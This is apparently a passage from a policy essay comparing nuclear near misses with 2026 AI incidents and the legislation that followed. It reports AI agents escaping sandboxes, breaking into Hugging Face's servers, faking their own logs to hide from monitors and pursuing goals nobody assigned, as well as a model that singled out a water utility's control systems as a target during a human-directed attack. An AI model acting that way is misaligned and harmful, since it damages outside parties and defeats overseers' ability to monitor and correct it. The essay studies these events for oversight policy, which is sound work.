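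Sagan's example is the B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968. It had been circling near the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if contact with the base was lost, its crew could report whether the base still existed. If the plane had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, NORAD would have lost contact with the radar and the plane at the same time and detected a nuclear explosion. This would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, and Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered it.

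Sagan also explains why organizations learned so little from close calls. Commanders had careers, budgets and reputations to protect, so they tended to keep such events quiet, blame junior operators or present the outcome as proof that the safeguards worked. The memo that reassured Carter in 1979 treated the outcome as proof of this kind, as did NASA's reviewers when they found a "safety factor" in a partly eroded seal.

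Defenders of the high reliability view, such as the political scientist Todd La Porte, can answer that the safeguards worked. Engineers install four safety devices because they expect some to fail. Since 1945 there has been no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental nuclear war, despite thousands of weapons and many false alarms.

This defence is strongest for NORAD, where operators could check the alarming screens against data from separate satellites and radars, and it was their job to do so. It is weaker for Goldsboro. If each of the bomb's four safety devices had an independent 1% chance of failing in a crash, at least three would fail together in only about four crashes in a million. Three failed at Goldsboro, even though there had been only a small number of crashes. The failures were most likely not independent, because the disintegrating aircraft put the bomb through much the same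 steps as a deliberate drop.

Safeguards deserve little credit for the outcome of Able Archer. The Board found that the officers involved had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", and called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

### Luck and the records that would reveal it

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that people who study nuclear weapons leave too little room for luck in their explanations. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he attributes overconfidence about nuclear crises to a failure to learn how limited control over them has been. By luck he means, roughly, that something other than human control prevented disaster. People who see only the good outcome credit deterrence or good management.

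A country with no known nuclear close calls may have had none, or may have kept the records secret. Governments decide which records to release, and the officials with the most to lose from a record's release may have a say in that decision. Even open archives can mislead. The historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out that East Germany's secret police shredded many files in 1989 but spared those that made its officers look competent.

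One way to test whether a good outcome was luck is to ask whether it would have been the same with a different person on duty. Petrov thought that some of his colleagues would have reported an attack, but Miles's evidence suggests that Moscow would probably have doubted the report. Historians can't replay that night with another officer, whereas Anthropic could rerun its models from saved transcripts.

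### How AI secrecy compares

AI companies have several of the same reasons to keep quiet, and they hold the transcripts, as the Air Force held the intercepts. A memo as frank as Jones's could become evidence in a lawsuit. Some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, reportedly resisted a wider search for misbehaving agents. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in left out the June alert, which made it sound more as if a safeguard had worked.

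Competition also discourages openness about failures. Cold War governments could argue that admitting a flaw would help the enemy. A company that describes its failures helps competitors avoid them, and it may look worse than companies that say nothing, as Anthropic did in METR's collection of incidents. Military uses of AI are also subject to official secrecy. The Pentagon kept its review of the school strike in Minab unpublished for months, and a close call inside a classified AI system might stay hidden for as long as Jones's memo did.

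So far, though, AI companies have disclosed incidents much faster. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins six days after finding them, and OpenAI disclosed its decision of 27 June within two months. Jones's memo took 44 years to reach the public, and the Board's report took 25.

AI company employees are also freer to speak about incidents than Perroots was. He spent six months "on a soapbox" about Able Archer, but only among people with the right security clearance. An AI engineer who describes an unclassified incident could be fired or sued, which is a serious deterrent, but usually wouldn't go to prison.

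The most important difference may be that outsiders have their own records. Western historians could not read East German and Czechoslovak files until the communist governments fell, whereas Hugging Face had logs of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But outsiders have such logs only when an agent reaches their systems. For the run of 26 and 27 June, the public depends on OpenAI's account, much as it once depended on the Air Force's account of Goldsboro.

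Outside investigators could reduce that dependence. The Board had wide access to secret files, but its report stayed secret for a generation. The outside team at OpenAI published within months, but could study only the period and questions OpenAI agreed to. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic will test whether investigators can have wide access and still publish promptly.

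## When near misses lead to new rules

Even a near miss that everyone knows about may not lead to new rules. Governments rewrite the rules after some bad events and ignore others that did as much harm. The best-known explanations for this come from two American political scientists.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event a potential "focusing event" if it is sudden and rare, it does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, the harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. A near miss can meet all these conditions. The timing matters because officials who hear of a problem first can deal with it quietly or put it off. Birkland also found that a disaster has more effect on policy when an organized group is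 ready to make use of it. Engineers and seismologists pressed for better building rules after earthquakes, but no comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought three things develop more or less separately: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have been developing, and the political mood. New rules become likely when all three come together. He called this a policy window, and it usually closes soon. Advocates may spend years with a finished proposal, waiting for a problem to attach it to. A law passed after a disaster can therefore be based on a proposal that predates the disaster, and may not fit it very well. Kingdon also doubted that one crisis was often enough. A crisis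 usually has to confirm a worry people already had, or come after others like it.

### The same mistake at two reactors

Three Mile Island is a good test of both accounts because almost the same thing had happened earlier at Davis-Besse. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open. The instruments made it look as if the reactor had plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps while water was still escaping. After about 20 minutes they understood what was happening and closed a second valve behind the first. The reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

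The lesson did reach Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor. In November 1977 one of its engineers, Joseph Kelly, proposed clearer instructions for operators at all the plants with its reactors. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. But the instructions never went out. The department that dealt with customers worried that leaving the pumps on could cause a different problem, and its question went unanswered for months. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had his own worries about Davis-Besse, and two of the agency's commissioners finally heard them in March 1979.

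Six days after that meeting, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators made the mistake Dunn had described, this time at 97% power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted. Very little radiation got out, so the accident was also a near miss for a major release of radiation.

The response was fast. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission reported that Dunn had written his warning 13 months before the accident. The NRC ordered changes to operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. In December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells all of them what goes wrong at any one. If the institute had existed in 1977, Kelly and Dunn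 would have had somewhere to send their advice.

The engineering lesson was the same at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and Dunn had stated it very clearly. The main difference was how many people knew about each event. Only the plant, the manufacturer and the regulator had heard about the valve at Davis-Besse, and each could decide that the matter could wait. Three Mile Island was on television for days, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. That fits Birkland's condition about timing.

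It fits Kingdon too, because some of the proposals were already written. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis had urged the NRC to make more use of data from operating plants. The program that calculates how close near misses came to core damage grew out of that advice, but it began only after the accident. The politics had also changed for the electricity companies, which the sociologist Joseph Rees called *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his book about their institute. They now believed that one more accident at any plant could finish the whole industry.

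Still, Three Mile Island is weak evidence that near misses lead to new rules, because the accident destroyed an expensive new reactor and frightened a large part of Pennsylvania. The Davis-Besse event caused no visible loss, and it led to two good memos but no new rules.

### AI events that drew little response

AI had events like the one at Davis-Besse before July 2026. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published in August 2026, asks why politicians reacted to the Hugging Face break-in but not to several similar earlier warnings.

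In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. The news made front pages and led to a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, but within weeks the sense of urgency had gone.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of the computer systems of Jalisco state. The attacker also got into a large city's water utility. Dragos, a security company, found that the attacker had not set out to reach the equipment that runs the water supply,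 but Claude identified it as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. If that had worked, the attack could have caused physical damage.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and disclosed that the model had broken out of its sandbox, reached the internet and, without being told to, posted on public web pages. OpenAI's agents did something similar on the German wiki a month later.

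The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident made a better story, came from a more authoritative source, and perhaps included more technical detail. Another obvious difference is that it had a victim outside the company.

| Event | Who made it public | Outside victim | Human attacker | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hackers use Claude | Anthropic, in its own report | Several organizations | Yes | One shared hearing |
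| Attacks on Mexican agencies | Little-known security companies | Nine agencies | Yes | Very little |
| Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | None | No | Very little |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | No | Letters, bills and an accord |

Technical detail is probably the weakest of these explanations, because Congress and the state attorneys general had acted by 3 August, before OpenAI's talk at Black Hat and more than three weeks before its technical report. Having an outside victim isn't enough either, since the attacks in Mexico had outside victims and caused no uproar, although the reaction was surely weaker because the victims were not American voters. The authority of whoever reports the incident explains more. Anthropic never gave the Mexican case a dedicated public report, and few people would have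 seen it in the middle of a system card. But authority doesn't explain why the Chinese case also faded, since Anthropic reported that one itself, prominently and in detail.

The last two columns suggest another explanation. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, a person was attacking someone, so officials could treat them as hacking, which they already knew about. Nobody was hurt when Mythos Preview got out. The Hugging Face intrusion was the only one of the four in which AI agents harmed an outsider without being told to.

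Two announcements about the same break-in provide a rough natural experiment. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken into its servers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. The political responses all came after the second announcement, the earliest within two days. That supports the essay's point about authoritative tellers, but the second announcement also changed the story, because until then a reader would have assumed that a criminal was behind the break-in.

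Four events are too few to tell five explanations apart. The Hugging Face incident may also have been more serious than the others, since the essay concedes that OpenAI's agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The order of events could have mattered as much as anything in the table. By late July, politicians had heard about AI hacking several times, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own within about two weeks. Kingdon would have expected a run of similar events to lead to new rules even if a single event could not.

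The response was also patchier than a list of letters and bills suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Congress in late July to demonstrate a new model. When reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings, he answered "not really", according to Zvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

### What followed, and whether the incident caused it

Almost everyone who proposed an AI rule after July mentioned the Hugging Face incident. That is weak evidence that the incident caused the proposals, because people trying to pass a bill will cite the latest scandal anyway. The evidence is stronger if a proposal was first made after the incident, or if it fits details of the incident that nobody would have thought of earlier.

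| Date in 2026 | Response | Status in early December | Link to the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Sponsors cite it, but the text is older |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with changes promised | Weak, since it grew from a June draft |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee and 15 attorneys general | Requests for information, not rules | Strong |
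| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Made too late in the session for passage to be likely | Strong |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Partial |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Delayed until at least January | None, according to its chief executive |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest case of an existing proposal that an incident was later used to justify. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the break-in as proof that the danger is "no longer theoretical". But the text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped the afternoon of 13 July, the same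 day Hugging Face was shutting the agents out and a week before OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack.

An earlier event fits the dates better. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it thought their safeguards against hacking were too weak. Lieu has argued that the government had to improvise with a trade rule that offers nothing between inaction and a total shutdown. The press release cites both events. The break-in can't have inspired the draft, but it may have hurried the bill along or won it supporters. On 6 August Lieu said the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill within the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

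At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, which should help the bill if it has to be reintroduced next year.

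Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. The FRONTIER Act would set national rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had released in draft on 4 June (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

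The main obstacle, as before the incident, is disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would replace weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, but the text had not appeared a week later. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In Kingdon's terms, the break-in supplied a problem and the proposals were ready, but the politics had hardly changed.

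The incident certainly prompted the two letters of 3 August. In one, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. In the other, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Letters take little effort and change no rules, but these may be the best evidence that the break-in was a warning shot, meaning that it persuaded people who were not already worried. The reactions of Lieu and a Google DeepMind employee are not evidence of this, because both were already worried. Lieu already had a bill drafted. The employee, who called the escapes a wake-up call in an interview with Business Insider, had already joined more than 1,100 others in the industry in signing a petition that asked Washington for a way to slow down.

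OpenAI opposed an earlier version of California's SB 53 and supported the final one only after the governor had signed it. Then OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, and the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. On 21 August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation, the gap the incident had exposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. But the legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether there was time to pass anything.

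People have offered less flattering reasons for the request. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs would weigh more on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules. Kimura acknowledged that the rules might be needed anyway. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill closely, made fun of the company's account of its own record but welcomed the request, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

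The White House Accord had several causes that are hard to separate. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of each board to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The meeting was meant to address public fears about AI, and communities across the country were also revolting against data centres. Another version of the report, *Read the deal* (2026), adds that some of the executives had called for a slowdown after several incidents of agents going rogue.

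The wording of the agreement offers a better clue. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that when the companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, they agreed to announce a plan for controls that would ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Few people would have put that phrase at the centre of an AI agreement before July. The companies are to have an internal safety team, an auditor and the plan by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards, and they also aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no date to finish by.

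The incident could easily get too much credit for Anthropic's delay. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, although it looks like a consequence of the summer's break-ins, some of them by Anthropic's own models. A company has some reason to credit foresight rather than alarm for such a decision, but there is no evidence against his account.

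### Would the new rules have caught it?

The incident was a cybersecurity problem, because the agents exploited weak servers, and also a control problem, because they pursued aims that nobody had given them. Securing the servers would not change the agents' habits, and human hackers could still exploit the servers even if the agents behaved better.

As written, the Kill Switch Act is mostly about control, but it would cover more near misses than SB 53, which generally requires somebody to have been hurt. Companies would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident, only one of which depends on harm (ten deaths or $100 million in damage). The others are interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs and pursued a goal of their own for days, which would seem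 to qualify as both concealment and pursuit of an unintended goal.

But the incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. A prosecutor could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside Hugging Face's servers has left that environment. That seems like common sense to me, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would argue that the phrase covers this incident.

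The bill also might well not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which its sponsors cited when they introduced it. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Most of the July agents were running a research model that OpenAI had never sold. The rest were mostly or entirely running GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and so had no revenue from the previous year. Zvi supports the bill but points out that every new model starts out exempt, and that the first day is the most dangerous.

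The remedy is also an odd fit, because OpenAI always had an off switch. Its staff saw no need to use it on 27 June, and in July they did not know that agents were attacking other companies. A switch would matter a great deal if a model resisted shutdown, or if a company refused to turn one off because it was making money, but it doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed a reason to use it. The bill's duties to report incidents and to preserve records after a shutdown order are more relevant to what went wrong in July than the off switch it is named after.

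OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" brings in near misses, but the third-party requirement excludes many of them. In the run of 26 and 27 June, the agents took over a server that belonged to OpenAI, so the rule would not obviously cover it. The German wiki had no confidential information to lose, so the rule would not cover that case. OpenAI drafted this cybersecurity rule just after a cybersecurity embarrassment of its own, and the rule would catch another incident like the one at Hugging Face more reliably than the events that led up to it.

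The accord is voluntary and covers both sides only in vague terms. An outside auditor visiting OpenAI in early July might have asked what happened to the 27 June alert, which would have been very useful. But the accord compares poorly with the nuclear industry's arrangements. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends its own inspectors to every plant and shares what it learns at each with all of them. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published commitments calls for auditors to pass lessons from one company to another. The institute also had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant. The accord has no regulator behind it, only a sentence saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

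### Drawing the wrong lesson

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page written by If Anyone Builds It in August 2025, predicted that people would misread an event like this. The page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Like Nick Bostrom in his story of the driverless truck, they expect people to blame any survivable failure on the system's weakness. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a weapon, for example, developers may reply that they need to build smarter models that are harder to trick, or better models for defence.

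A year later OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, came close to doing this. He told the Guardian to expect persistent attacks by AI systems, chiefly from openly available models that lag months behind the best. "You're going to need to have really superior models to fend them off," he said. The agents that had just attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI itself, and most of them were running a new, unreleased model. Lehane may be right about defence, since a hospital facing automated attacks will want automated help. But someone who learned only that defence requires superior models would respond to an escape by building a more capable one. Lehane also wants a national law with compulsory safety standards and a way to pause development.

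Shocks have sped up action before. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans took it as a warning that they were behind and spent money to catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, though that government had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it. This example fits a less comforting version of Kingdon's theory, in which the proposal that wins may be the one that was ready, whatever the problem was.

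The same suspicion has to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who also had their answer before the event. They would call anything short of a halt the wrong lesson. An overreaction is possible too. Some supporters of nuclear power think the rules that followed Three Mile Island helped to make reactors too expensive, and that people then burned more coal, which kills far more of them. (Orders for new American reactors had in fact dried up before the accident, so the rules can't take all the blame.)

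### A warning that nobody can use

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a warning is of little use to people who don't understand what caused the failure. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft in detail, and they traced the probable cause to a wire whose insulation had worn away near a leaking coolant pipe. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch against the pressure. NASA changed the design and later landed six crews on the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but did not know what to stop doing, because they did not know that mercury was the poison.

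On this view, AI developers are closer to the alchemists. When a model does something nobody asked for, they train it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out where it came from. Anthropic's study of its own break-ins partly supports this. It found no single root cause, though it went much deeper than the page suggests companies do.

A sceptic could answer that aviation has the same problem with pilots. Nobody can trace a pilot's error to a particular brain cell, yet flying is very safe because airlines use checklists, second pilots and alarms to keep errors from becoming crashes. Three Mile Island was partly caused by human error, and the NRC did not need a theory of the mind to improve operators' training. I think this is a good answer as far as barriers are concerned, because stronger ones would have stopped the July attack whatever the agents were inclined to do.

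That answer works less well for the agents themselves. Unlike pilots, agents may look for ways around the rules, and developers replace them every few months with new models. Dunn could write his remedy as an instruction that any operator could follow, which was to leave the pumps running until they were sure. Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in the task, which may be the closest equivalent for an AI agent. The reminder usually worked when the model had just read it, but often failed a few turns later.
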